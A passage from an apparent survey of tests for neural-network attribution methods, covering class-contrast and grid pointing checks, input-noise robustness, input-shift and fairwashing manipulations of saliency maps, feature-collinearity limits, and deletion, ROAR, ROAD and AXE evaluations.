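The Spearman result is more informative here. The comparison used signed scores, so it avoids the usual distortion from dropped signs. By Binder and colleagues' argument, a faithful map could keep some of its structure because the convolutional layers were intact, but random class scores should still have turned some evidence for the class into evidence against it. *Hidden Monotonicity* attributes the insensitivity to the method's non-negative weight matrices, which make the gradients so large that changes in the last layers have little effect. Non-negative matrices are also central to Sixt and colleagues' proof. SSIM alone would have favoured SplitLRP over Integrated Gradients.

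## Changing the target class, the input or the implementation

An attribution method can react strongly to randomised weights and still return nearly the same map for "dog" and "cat", or a different map every time it runs. Three checks can reveal such faults while keeping the predictor working. The contrastivity check changes the target class, the continuity check adds a little noise to the input, and the consistency check rebuilds the predictor so that it computes the same function in a different way.

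### One image, two classes

The basic check for contrastivity is target sensitivity: compute the maps of one image for two classes and measure how much they differ. Nauta and colleagues found it only in papers on heat maps, with measures ranging from the distance between the scores to SSIM. *CASE* (2025) uses the overlap of the highest scores. If *T*ₖ(*A*) is the set of the *k* highest-scoring features in the map for class *A*, one can write the overlap as

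$$O_k = \frac{|T_k(A)\cap T_k(B)|}{k}.$$

Identical maps score 1, and unrelated maps of *n* features score *k*/*n* on average. *CASE* applied the test to five methods from the Grad-CAM family, on four convolutional architectures and two data sets. Most failed to distinguish the classes, even when the classes had little in common. The backpropagation rules that lose information about the last layers also fail, because the chosen class enters their calculation only at the output.

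Similar classes may share evidence, so a high overlap between their maps is not always an error. Suppose a linear predictor scores "husky" as 5 × ears + collar and "wolf" as 5 × ears + snow. The gradient maps over ears, collar and snow are (5, 1, 0) and (5, 0, 1). Both maps are exactly right, but they have the same top feature, so *O*₁ is 1. To explain why the predictor scored "husky" above "wolf", one can use the gradient map of the difference between the two scores, which is (0, 1, −1).

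Dropping signs can also produce a false failure. If a two-class predictor has a single output *f* for "dog" and uses −*f* for "cat", the two gradient maps differ only in sign. This is correct, because whatever counts for "dog" counts equally against "cat". However, the overlap between their absolute scores is 1, so the method fails the test. Conversely, a method that produced a different random pattern for each class would pass easily.

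In a stricter version, which Nauta and colleagues also describe, the researcher generates a map for a class that is absent from the image, choosing the one with the lowest predicted probability, and counts how often the map is not empty. This makes sense only for positive evidence. A photograph of a dog may get a low score for "aeroplane" because fur counts against that class, and a faithful signed map would then contain negative scores. The result also depends on how the software displays the map, because stretching every map to full brightness makes a nearly empty one look as full as any other. A method that always returned an empty map would also get a perfect result.

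### Several images in a grid

The Grid Pointing Game avoids comparing two maps. The researcher places images of different classes in a grid, explains one class at a time, and measures the share of the positive scores that falls in the right cell:

$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{cell } i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{\text{all } p} A^+(p)},$$

where *A*⁺(*p*) is the score of pixel *p* if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If the four cells of a 2 × 2 grid receive 6, 2, 1 and 1 units of positive score and the target is in the first, *L* is 0.6. Scores spread evenly over the grid would give 0.25, and so, on average, would an edge detector.

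Rao, Böhle and Schiele ran this test on the image classifiers VGG11 and ResNet-18 in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022). They used only photographs the network had classified with at least 99% confidence, and computed 2,000 maps per method. For the gradient, Guided Backpropagation, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, positive scores were nearly as likely to fall outside the correct cell as inside it, but Grad-CAM did well.

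But Grad-CAM explains only the last part of the network, which is an easier task. When Rao and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients and gradient times input to the same late layer, both did about as well as Grad-CAM. Blurring the pixel-level maps also helped. On VGG11, Integrated Gradients with a blur 257 pixels wide scored higher than Grad-CAM, although it explained the whole network. But each cell was only 224 pixels wide, so a score obtained with this blur gives little information about the detail inside a cell.

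Shared evidence is a problem here too. In one grid, two cells held dogs of different breeds, and the network's score for one breed also depended on the other dog. A map that marked both dogs would have been faithful to the network but would have scored lower. Rao and colleagues therefore built a variant called DiFull, in which each cell passes through the network separately and has its own classification layer. Pixels outside a cell can't influence its score, so any attribution to them must be wrong.

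They also put the same class in two opposite corners. Only one copy could affect the score being explained, but Grad-CAM marked both because it gives each feature map a single weight, which applies wherever that map is active.

The gradient-based methods scored almost perfectly on DiFull, because the gradient at a disconnected pixel is zero. Guided Backpropagation did equally well, although its maps hardly depend on the class, because the separate wiring is enough to confine its map to the right cell. DiFull therefore detects attributions to pixels that could not have mattered, but it does not test contrastivity. As Rao and colleagues acknowledge, it also does not test whether the scores inside the right cell are correct.

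### Small changes to the input

The usual check for continuity has four steps:

1. Compute the prediction and the map for an input *x*.
2. Add a small amount of noise to get *x*′.
3. Confirm that the prediction has not moved, and discard *x*′ if it has.
4. Compare the two maps.

The third step matters because an adversarial example, a tiny change designed to flip the predicted class, should change the map.

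Random noise shows how much a map typically changes. To find the worst case, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, searched the neighbourhood of *x* for the largest change in the map relative to the distance moved. This largest ratio, called the local Lipschitz estimate, is one of the two common robustness measures. They searched by trial because many attribution methods are not differentiable, and allowed 200 evaluations per input, or 40 for the slower LIME and SHAP. Small amounts of noise made no sense for a data set of criminal defendants with mostly categorical features, so they compared each defendant only with similar ones among about 600 test cases.

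In one photograph of a bull mastiff, the search found a practically invisible change that moved the classifier's confidence only from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but produced strikingly different gradient maps. On handwritten digits, small changes affected all the methods, and LIME most of all. LIME scores whole patches of the image, so a slight change can switch a large area on or off.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola name no ideal value and use the estimate only to compare methods. The maps need to be on a common scale before they are compared, because the estimate grows with the scores. If one method's scores are ten times another's but otherwise identical, its estimate is also ten times as high.

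In ReLU networks, the estimate for gradient maps can also be infinite. The gradient of ReLU(*x*) is 0 below zero and 1 above it. For two points at −*t* and *t*, the change in gradient divided by the distance between them is 1/(2*t*), which grows without limit as *t* shrinks. In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) therefore prefer maximum sensitivity, which is the largest change, not divided by distance. In this example it never exceeds 1.

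Yeh and colleagues point out that a method that returns the same map for every input scores a perfect 0 on both measures. A continuity score is therefore useful only alongside a separate test of correctness.

A method can also produce maps that vary less with the input without being fully constant. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that SmoothGrad's maps change by at most *G*/(2σ) per unit of distance between inputs, where *G* is the predictor's largest gradient and σ is the standard deviation of the added noise. With *G* = 10, raising σ from 0.1 to 1 lowers this limit from 50 to 5. A developer can therefore meet almost any stability target by adding enough noise.

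Some smoothing is still useful. On MNIST, Yeh and colleagues found that applying SmoothGrad to the gradient reduced maximum sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity, the error in predicting output changes from the map, from 4.12 to 1.84. On ImageNet, smoothing gradient times input halved its sensitivity but barely changed its infidelity, from 0.25 to 0.24. A method they had designed to minimise infidelity had the lowest infidelity on ImageNet, 0.04, but also the highest sensitivity, 1.33, so a ranking by stability alone would have put it last.

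Sarpong and Commey see the real conflict as one between describing the predictor at one point and describing its average behaviour over a neighbourhood. Which is better depends on the purpose. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that someone debugging a predictor may want to see every influence, including unstable reactions to background noise. Someone studying the phenomenon behind the data needs the influences that persist across inputs, and may want a map that is more stable than the predictor.

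In *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations*, Tan tests whether the map changes when the prediction does, rather than requiring the map to be stable. The procedure divides an image into patches of about 50 pixels and hides random combinations of them, 5,000 times per image. It then estimates how strongly each patch affects the prediction and the map, and computes the Spearman correlation between the two sets of estimates. A constant map has no advantage in this test because no patch affects it. Tan also scores a random explanation as a baseline.

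Because Spearman correlation ignores position, this check would give exactly the same result for a method that produces good maps and for one that moves every score in those maps to a wrong pixel, always in the same way.

### Repeat runs and equivalent networks

The simplest consistency check is to run the method several times on the same predictor and input, with different random seeds, and compare the maps. For LIME and sampled versions of SHAP, the random error falls with the square root of the number of samples, so halving the differences between runs takes about four times as many samples. Fixing the seed makes the maps identical, but it hides the random error without reducing it.

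Guided Backpropagation violates implementation invariance, as a one-variable example shows. The predictors *f*(*x*) = *x* and *g*(*x*) = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(−*x*) are the same function, with gradient 1. At *x* = −2, only the second ReLU in *g* is active, and its output is multiplied by −1. Guided Backpropagation sets the resulting negative gradient to zero, so its score is 0 for *g* but 1 for *f*, which contains no ReLU.

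Researchers can turn this into a test for a trained network by replacing any value *x* inside the network with ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(−*x*), which leaves every output unchanged. Other constructions are too easy to pass. For example, doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights also preserves the function, but the two factors cancel in Guided Backpropagation too, so it passes.

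Methods that use only the predictor's outputs, such as LIME with a fixed seed, satisfy implementation invariance by design. So does an edge detector.

### Shifting the input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, proposed a related requirement, input invariance. They add a constant vector *m* to every input and adjust the biases in the first layer so that the network's outputs stay the same. For a neuron with weights *w* and bias *b*₁, the new bias is

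$$b_2 = b_1 - w\cdot m .$$

A neuron with weights (2, 1) and bias 0 receives a two-pixel image, (0.9, 0.2), where 0 is black and 1 is white. Its output is 1.8 + 0.2 = 2. Subtracting 1 from every pixel makes black −1 and white 0, so the image becomes (−0.1, −0.8). Changing the bias to 0 − (−2 − 1) = 3 keeps the output at −0.2 − 0.8 + 3 = 2.

The gradient is still (2, 1), but gradient times input changes from (1.8, 0.2) to (−0.2, −0.8). Both pixels now seem to lower the output, and the second has the larger score in absolute value. The picture and the decision are the same as before, and only the numbers that encode brightness have changed.

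Kindermans and colleagues applied the same shift to a digit classifier with three layers of 1,024 neurons, which was 98.3% accurate with either encoding. The gradient and Guided Backpropagation gave identical maps for both versions. Gradient times input, LRP, and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero all failed. Integrated Gradients passed with a black image as the baseline, because that baseline shifts along with the input. SmoothGrad passed only when the method it averaged also passed.

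A different shift defeated the black baseline too. Gradient times input will display any chosen picture *s* for a particular input if one sets

$$m = \frac{s}{\nabla f(x)} - x ,$$

dividing pixel by pixel. The shifted input is then *s*/∇*f*(*x*), and multiplying it by the gradient gives *s*. Kindermans and colleagues used a hand-drawn cat and limited the shift to 0.3 per pixel so that the digit stayed visible. The maps of gradient times input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with either baseline visibly showed a cat as the explanation for a digit.

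The failures under the uniform shift are partly a matter of interpretation. Zero means black in the original encoding and white in the shifted one, so Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline compares the digit with a black image in the original encoding and a white image in the shifted one. The two comparisons can have different correct attributions. The check exposes a choice of baseline that the user may not know they have made. Gradient times input also has zero as an implicit reference point, but no setting for changing it.

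### The same outputs with any map one likes

Whereas input shifts change the data, *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) changes the predictor. Its theorem assumes that the data lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are features, as photographs probably do among all possible arrangements of pixels. Training determines the predictor's outputs on this surface, but not how steeply they rise or fall in directions that leave it, and the gradient map consists mostly of slopes in those directions.

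For any target map, there is a second predictor that agrees with the original on all the data and whose gradient map approximates the target. If the surface has *d* dimensions, there are *D* features, and all scores lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the mean squared error between the two maps is at most *d*/*D*. With 10,000 pixels and a surface of 100 dimensions, the error is at most 0.01. The theorem also covers gradient times input and a common version of LRP.

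Anders and colleagues illustrate this with a bank whose predictor discriminates against women. It scores applicants by 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income, so its gradient map is (0.9, 0.1) and reveals the problem. The bank then adds a third column for taxes, which are always 0.4 × income, and changes the score to

$$0.9\,\text{gender} + 0.1\,\text{income} + 1000\,(0.4\,\text{income} - \text{taxes}).$$

The term in brackets is zero for every applicant, so no decision changes. But the gradient map is now (0.9, 400.1, −1000), which makes gender seem irrelevant.

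For image classifiers, a second network was trained to match the original's outputs while producing attribution maps that matched a target in the shape of the number 42. On new images, its maps had a structural similarity (SSIM) of about 0.8 with the target, while accuracy changed by only about 0.2 percentage points. The same manipulated network produced misleading maps for the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients.

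The gradient does not violate implementation invariance here, because the bank's two predictors would disagree about an applicant whose taxes did not match their income. The new map accurately describes the new predictor, but mostly its behaviour on applicants who cannot exist. To test implementation invariance, researchers therefore need networks that are equivalent by construction, because agreement on a test set is not enough. A method can pass every consistency check and still produce the bank's misleading map, so these checks offer no protection against a developer who wants to hide something.

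Anders and colleagues propose removing the part of the map that points away from the data. In the bank's case, both predictors' maps then become about (0.9, 0.09, 0.03), and gender is again the dominant feature. For images, one first has to estimate the surface, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. A developer who knows about the correction can try to manipulate the corrected maps as well, though with much less success.

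### Collinear features and the 2026 impossibility result

The bank chose its predictor on purpose, but chance can have a similar effect when features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of such features can have all of three properties:

- **Faithful:** it places feature *j* above feature *k* whenever the predictor's importance score for *j* is higher.
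- **Stable:** it is the same for every predictor that the training procedure might produce.
- **Complete:** it puts every pair of features in order, without ties.

Here, "stable" refers to retraining, not to small changes in the input as it does elsewhere in the attribution literature. "Complete" also has a different meaning here and does not mean that scores add up to the output. The importance scores describe a predictor as a whole, for example by averaging absolute SHAP values over many inputs.

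The lender's table with two identical income columns shows how the proof works. One training run may produce 0.7*x*₁ + 0.3*x*₂, and another 0.3*x*₁ + 0.7*x*₂. The two predictors give each customer the same score, but the first relies more on *x*₁ and the second on *x*₂. A complete ranking must put one column first, say *x*₁. If the ranking is also stable, it must put *x*₁ first for both predictors, which is unfaithful to the second. If both outcomes are equally likely, any fixed order is wrong for half of the predictors, and the faithful rankings of two separately trained predictors differ half of the time.

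The proof's only assumption is that, for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce one predictor that favours the first and another that favours the second. Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property. They checked the theorem with the proof assistant Lean, but it applies to a given data set only if the property holds there.

They argue that it holds for any correlation above zero if training is random and treats the features alike. That claim is too broad, because the argument also requires the features to be interchangeable in the data. Suppose loan defaults depend only on income, and spending has a correlation of 0.5 with income. Given enough data, income will rank first in almost every training run, so a ranking can be faithful, stable and complete.

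Their experiments suggest that instability is common, but that the order of features often flips less than half the time. Instability appeared in 68% of 77 public data sets. In synthetic data with correlations from 0.5 to 0.9, the order of features within a group flipped in 16% to 19% of comparisons between single models.

Caraker and colleagues recommend giving up completeness. Their method, DASH, averages the importance scores of separately trained models and reports a tie where the order remains uncertain. With 25 models, the flip rate in the synthetic data fell to 3–4%. In a breast cancer data set, one pair of features still flipped 29.8% of the time with 25 models, and its order became stable only with 50.

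An average over 25 models describes what the training procedure tends to produce. But a rejected loan applicant wants to know about the one model that made the decision, and a faithful ranking can change when the bank retrains that model. A consistency check that compares maps across training seeds will penalize the attribution method for this change, even when every map is correct.

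## Deleting features and keeping only the important ones

An attribution method can pass every check on the weights, the target class and the input and still rank the features wrongly. Deletion tests check the ranking itself, because removing a feature that mattered to a prediction should change the predictor's output. Sarpong and Commey point out that this requires only the predictor and the attribution map, with no human annotation. But a trained predictor needs a value for every feature, so researchers can only replace a pixel, not remove it, and the result depends on the replacement.

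### From one feature to a curve

Single deletion replaces one feature at a time and compares the resulting change in the output with that feature's score, usually by correlating the two. Setting the investor's first investment to zero lowers the forecast by 105,000 dollars, and setting the second to zero lowers it by 10,000. Gradient times input assigns exactly these amounts as the scores.

Incremental deletion removes the features one after another, starting with the highest score, and leaves them out. Suppose a classifier divides a photograph into five patches and calculates its score for "dog" as

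$$f = 0.10 + 0.35a + 0.30b + 0.15c,$$

where each letter is 1 while that patch is intact and 0 after its removal. Patches *d* and *e* have no effect. The classifier answers "dog" when the score is above 0.5. Insertion works the other way round, adding patches to an empty image. The area in the last column is the average height of the curve.

| Procedure | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
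| Deletion, *a* to *e* | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Deletion, random order (average) | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Deletion, *e* to *a* | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Insertion, *a* to *e* | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

The first row gives values for three Co-12 properties. The curve falls faster than under random removal, with an area under it of 0.30 instead of 0.50, which is evidence for correctness. Output-completeness depends on the score after all the features marked important are removed. If the map marks *a*, *b* and *c*, that score is 0.10 and the answer is no longer "dog". Compactness is the number of removals needed to change the answer, which is two.

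The deletion check uses only one point on this curve. It removes everything the map marks and tests whether the decision changes. The preservation check keeps only what the map marks and tests whether the decision stays the same. Here the score with *a*, *b* and *c* alone is 0.90, so the map passes both checks.

Some researchers subtract the deletion area from the insertion area, as in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026). The difference is 0.40 for the correct order and 0 for a random one. Others report the average drop in output, for which higher is better, so readers need to check whether a higher published score is better or worse.

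Any method should at least beat random removal, but well-known methods sometimes don't. In *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025), SHAP and MAPLE, another method that fits local linear models, had worse average insertion scores than a random ordering. The replacement values were random numbers, which may have contributed to this.

### When either of two features is enough

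Deletion is harder to interpret when one feature can replace another. For example, the function *x*₁ OR *x*₂ is 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1. If the input is (1, 1) and deleted features are set to 0, deleting *x*₁ gives (0, 1) and deleting *x*₂ gives (1, 0). The output is still 1 in both cases, so both features seem useless when deleted one at a time, although deleting both changes the output to 0.

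The Shapley value averages each feature's contribution over both orders in which the features can be added to (0, 0). Whichever feature comes first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing, so each scores (1 + 0)/2 = ½. Single deletion measures whether the output would change without one feature, while the Shapley value divides credit for the output between the features, so a low score for the Shapley map on a single-deletion test here does not show that the map is wrong.

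Incremental deletion does better than single deletion in this case. If we add a third feature, *x*₃, that has no effect, single deletion gives all three features a score of 0. Incremental deletion in the order *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ gives outputs of 1, 1, 0 and 0, and an area of 0.50. The order *x*₁, *x*₃, *x*₂ gives outputs of 1, 1, 1 and 0, and an area of 0.83. The average area over all orders is 0.72.

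The preservation and deletion checks can also give different results for the OR function. A map that marks only *x*₁ passes the preservation check, because *x*₁ alone keeps the output at 1. It fails the deletion check, because *x*₂ still keeps the output at 1 after *x*₁ is deleted.

### Inputs unlike the training data

An image with half its pixels painted grey is out-of-distribution, meaning it is unlike anything in the training data. The predictor may change its answer because the image is strange, even if the evidence is still there. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. Networks trained from scratch on photographs altered in the same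 way reached 63.53%, so most of the useful information had survived.

The replacement value can also determine which method scores best. Setting the investor's holdings to zero changes the forecast most for the first investment, which favours gradient times input. Adding a random amount between 0 and 1 dollar changes the forecast by an average of 0.525 dollars for the first investment and 5 dollars for the second, which favours the gradient. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, derive the same result for linear predictors in general. With zero as the replacement, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients are among the methods with the best possible deletion score. With added noise, the gradient and SmoothGrad are best.

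Picard and colleagues also compared 11 replacements on a ResNet-50. The deletion ranking varied greatly with the replacement, while the insertion ranking was much more stable. They argue that this stability is misleading. Insertion starts from an artificial image, and on average 80% of its score came from out-of-distribution inputs, so methods score well mainly by quickly restoring something the network recognises. Most of the deletion score comes from the early steps, while the image is still close to the original. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimised maps directly for the insertion score and found that black inputs with no content could produce high confidence.

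Blurring a region looks more natural than painting it grey, but it leaves coarse colours and shapes in place. If a classifier recognises lemons by their yellow colour, blurring the lemon removes little of the evidence, so a correct map gets a poor score. Picard and colleagues found a similar trade-off among the usual replacements, where those that removed more information also pushed the image further from the training data.

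An image generator can fill the deleted region with realistic content, but it may restore the evidence that the test removed. Picard and colleagues return to the classifier that relies on snow. A correct map marks the snow, so the test removes it. The generator then uses the rest of the picture to fill the region with new snow. If the test removes the animal instead, the generator may fill that region with snow too, which strengthens the evidence.

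Their own replacement is an image optimised to bring the activations in the network's second-to-last layer as close to zero as possible. It gave a better trade-off than the usual choices, but every network needs its own image, and the optimisation may not find the best one.

### Retraining after removal

The test proposed by Hooker and colleagues, ROAR (remove and retrain), lets a network adapt to the damage:

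1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of each image's pixels, those with the highest scores, with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the damaged training images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the damaged test images. The lower it is, the better the attribution method.

They first tried this on artificial data with 16 features, four of which carried information about the label. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even when features were removed in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones first, so even that ranking seemed to work. With retraining, accuracy under the same ranking stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

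On three photo datasets, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did worse than random removal and no better than an edge detector. Two SmoothGrad variants did far better than random removal: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

But ROAR tests a retrained predictor instead of the original. Suppose the lender's predictor uses only the income column *x*₁ and ignores its copy, *x*₂. A correct map ranks *x*₁ first. When ROAR removes *x*₁, the new predictor learns from *x*₂, and accuracy does not fall. An incorrect map that ranks *x*₂ first gets the same result. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is different and that accuracy may hold until every redundant feature is gone. They therefore remove different fractions of the pixels, from 10% to 90%. This can reveal redundancy,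 but not which copy the original predictor used.

ROAR also takes a lot of computation. The study required training five networks on each of 540 modified data sets. ROAR measures accuracy over a whole data set, so it cannot score an individual map.

### Information in the shape of the hole

A retrained network can also learn from the location of the deleted features. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann et al., 2022) gives the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map marks the object, so the test paints over the left side in one class and the right side in the other. The retrained network can then tell the class from the position of the paint, so its accuracy stays high and the test gives the good map a poor score.

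They describe the leak with mutual information, *I*, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. If *C* is the class, *M* the mask of removed pixels and *x*′ the image after filling, then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x').$$

The left side limits how accurate the retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the shape of the mask, and the third is what the mask would still add once the filled image is known. In the example, "left or right" is one bit, and the mask reveals all of it. The remaining pixels add nothing, and the mask adds nothing to the filled image because the paint is visible there, so the sum is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit. That is enough for perfect accuracy, although the object is gone.

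The leak is large in practice. Rong and colleagues trained a network to classify the ten classes of CIFAR-10 from the masks alone, without any pixel values, and it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full images. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) created such a leak on purpose in *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*. When they removed the central part of each image, a retrained network still reached 66% accuracy. When they also removed a small region at the edge whose position depended on the class, accuracy rose to 88%.

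Rong and colleagues' remedy, ROAD (remove and debias), makes the missing pixels hard to see. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours (⅙ for each direct neighbour and ¹⁄₁₂ for each diagonal one) and adds a little noise. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the software solves the equations for all of them together.

With this filling, rankings of eight attribution methods with and without retraining correlated at 0.84 when the highest-scoring pixels were removed first, and at 0.94 when the lowest-scoring were removed first. Retraining therefore seemed unnecessary, so ROAD skips it and uses the original predictor. This cut the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds. But *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes that ROAD works only for images, because it relies on neighbouring pixels being alike. ROAD also fills large holes with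 a smooth blur that few photographs contain, so the inputs may still be out-of-distribution.

ROAR and ROAD both favour maps that mark compact areas. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of the pixels from photographs of birds and retrained networks on the altered images. Accuracy was 71% when they chose the pixels at random and 28% when they removed a single random rectangle of the same size, although neither choice depends on the predictor. Blurring the attribution maps also improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81.

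Song and colleagues prove that such blurring cannot add information about the predictor. Blurring can still make the ranking of pixels more accurate by averaging out noise, so not every improvement is spurious. Comparing maps with random blocks as well as random pixels would help separate real improvements from spurious ones. Some of the lead of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad may also come from the shape of the regions they remove. Hooker and colleagues observed that these two methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels.

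### Are the deletion scores reliable?

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, applied methods from psychological testing to the deletion tests themselves. They treated each image as an examiner who ranks the attribution methods, and measured how far the examiners agreed with Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings are random.

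They scored four attribution methods and an edge detector on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. The highest alpha was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector, and researchers often regard anything below 0.65 as unreliable. An average over 10,000 images can therefore be very precise and still be a poor guide to which method will do best on the next image. Low agreement is not necessarily the test's fault, because different methods may really be better at explaining different images.

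The results were harder to defend when Tomsett and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring pixels first. In this order, a good map should keep the output high for as long as possible. With deleted pixels filled in the average colour, gradient times input was the best method when the highest-scoring pixels were deleted first, but the worst when the order was reversed. The edge detector was among the best in the reversed test. Tomsett and colleagues attribute this to its low scores for areas of uniform colour, where filling in the average colour destroys little. Single deletion agreed only weakly with incremental deletion, with correlations between 0.00 and 0.34 depending on the method.

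They used one small network and present their results as proof only that such scores can be unreliable. How the deleted pixels are filled in seems to explain much of the conflict between the two deletion orders. For the eight methods Rong and colleagues tested, the correlation between the rankings from the two orders rose from 0.01 with average-colour filling to 0.58 with ROAD's filling. This is also a reason for caution about the conflict between the results of occlusion tests and weight randomisation, since occlusion is a form of incremental deletion.

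Consistent scores would not show that a test is valid either. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024), which reuses two of these reliability tests, treats reliability as necessary but not sufficient for validity. For example, a test that ranked the edge detector first on every image would be perfectly reliable but not valid, because an edge detector does not use the model.

### Soundness and completeness

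A deletion curve depends only on the order of the scores. Li and colleagues give the example of the maps (1, 2, 3) and (1, 1.1, 100), which produce identical curves although only the second makes one feature overwhelmingly important. They propose two measures that also take account of the size of the scores. If *A* is the set of features with a positive score, *P* the set the predictor really uses, η the score of a feature and φ the amount of predictive information in it, then

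$$\text{soundness} = \frac{\sum_{A\cap P}\eta}{\sum_{A}\eta}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_{A\cap P}\varphi}{\sum_{P}\varphi}.$$

Suppose a map gives the five patches of the dog photograph the scores (0.6, 0.3, 0, 0.1, 0), wrongly marking *d* and omitting *c*. Soundness, the share of the total score on patches that matter, is 0.9/1.0 = 0.90. If φ is each patch's contribution, completeness, the share of the total contribution that the map captures, is (0.35 + 0.30)/0.80 = 0.81. False positives lower soundness and omissions lower completeness, whereas a single deletion score combines the two errors.

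For a real network, *P* and φ are unknown. Li and colleagues assume that if the predictor performs better on one set of features than on another, the first set contains more predictive information. To estimate soundness, they insert features in batches, in order of their scores, and count a batch as non-predictive if it raises accuracy by less than a small threshold.

This avoids retraining, but the predictor again has to classify incomplete images. Redundant features also remain a problem. In the OR function, inserting *x*₂ after *x*₁ does not raise the output, so the procedure would count *x*₂ as a false positive even though the function uses it.

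### AXE: predicting the output from real data

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, reject deletion altogether for tables of data. They propose three principles for any measure of explanation quality:

- **Local contextualisation:** it should not always favour the same explanation when the input changes.
- **Model relativism:** it should not always favour the same explanation when the predictor changes.
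- **On-manifold evaluation:** it should not depend on how the predictor treats unrealistic inputs.

They argue that comparison with an ideal explanation violates the first two. Benchmarks often use a linear predictor's weights as the ideal explanation for every input, and many of the comparisons use only the order or sign of the scores. An explanation then gets the same mark whether the weights are (0.99, 0.01) or (0.99, 0.98), although the first predictor nearly ignores the second feature and the other uses both features about equally.

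Among perturbation measures, they criticise the prediction gap, which adds random noise to the top features and records the average change in output. It violates the third principle and favours methods that resemble it. LIME, for example, also relies on randomly altered inputs, so the test largely repeats LIME's calculation. Deletion tests also favour methods that resemble them. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that a method that scores features by zeroing them should in theory be unbeatable when the test measures the change in probability.

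The measure Rawal and colleagues propose instead, AXE, never alters an input:

1. For one row of the table, take the *n* features with the largest absolute scores.
2. Using only those columns, find the *k* most similar rows.
3. Predict the row's output from the predictor's outputs for those neighbours.
4. Repeat for every row and report the share of outputs recovered correctly.

AXE was tested on predictors that based their decisions on gender or race but were built to make LIME or SHAP identify a harmless decoy feature as important. In all ten cases, AXE scored the explanation that identified the protected attribute above those that identified a decoy. The prediction gap did so in seven cases, and its counterpart for unimportant features did so in three. AXE also handles the OR function. Every row with *x*₁ = 1 has the output 1, and the same holds for *x*₂, so at (1, 1) either feature alone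 is enough to predict the output and gets the full score.

However, AXE has some of the faults it was meant to avoid. With *n* = 1, the explanations (0.99, 0.01) and (−0.51, 0.50) get the same score, because AXE discards signs and sizes. AXE is also biased towards one method. A procedure that picks whichever columns best predict the output in each row would get the best score, using only a table of the predictor's outputs. AXE satisfies model relativism only as far as predictors' outputs differ, since two predictors that agree on every row get identical scores for any given explanation.

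In the lender's table, if the predictor approves everyone whose income in *x*₁ exceeds a limit, an explanation that names the unused copy *x*₂ recovers every decision and scores the same as the correct explanation. AXE therefore measures output-completeness rather than correctness. In the tests on gender and race, explanations that named features the predictor ignored still scored between 0.53 and 0.79, and a decoy closely correlated with race could score almost as high as race.

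AXE satisfies the third principle and therefore cannot distinguish the two income columns. They agree in every real row, so only an unrealistic row in which they differ could show which one the predictor uses.

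## Testing against a known right answer

Whoever wrote the lender's predictor knows which of the two identical income columns it uses. Tests with a known right answer depend on this kind of knowledge. To get it, researchers write a predictor by hand, design data that leave only one way to solve the task, or add a feature that must affect the output or cannot affect it. If an attribution map contradicts the right answer, the method is at fault, provided that the answer holds for the predictor being tested, which is the hard part to establish.

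### Predictors built by hand

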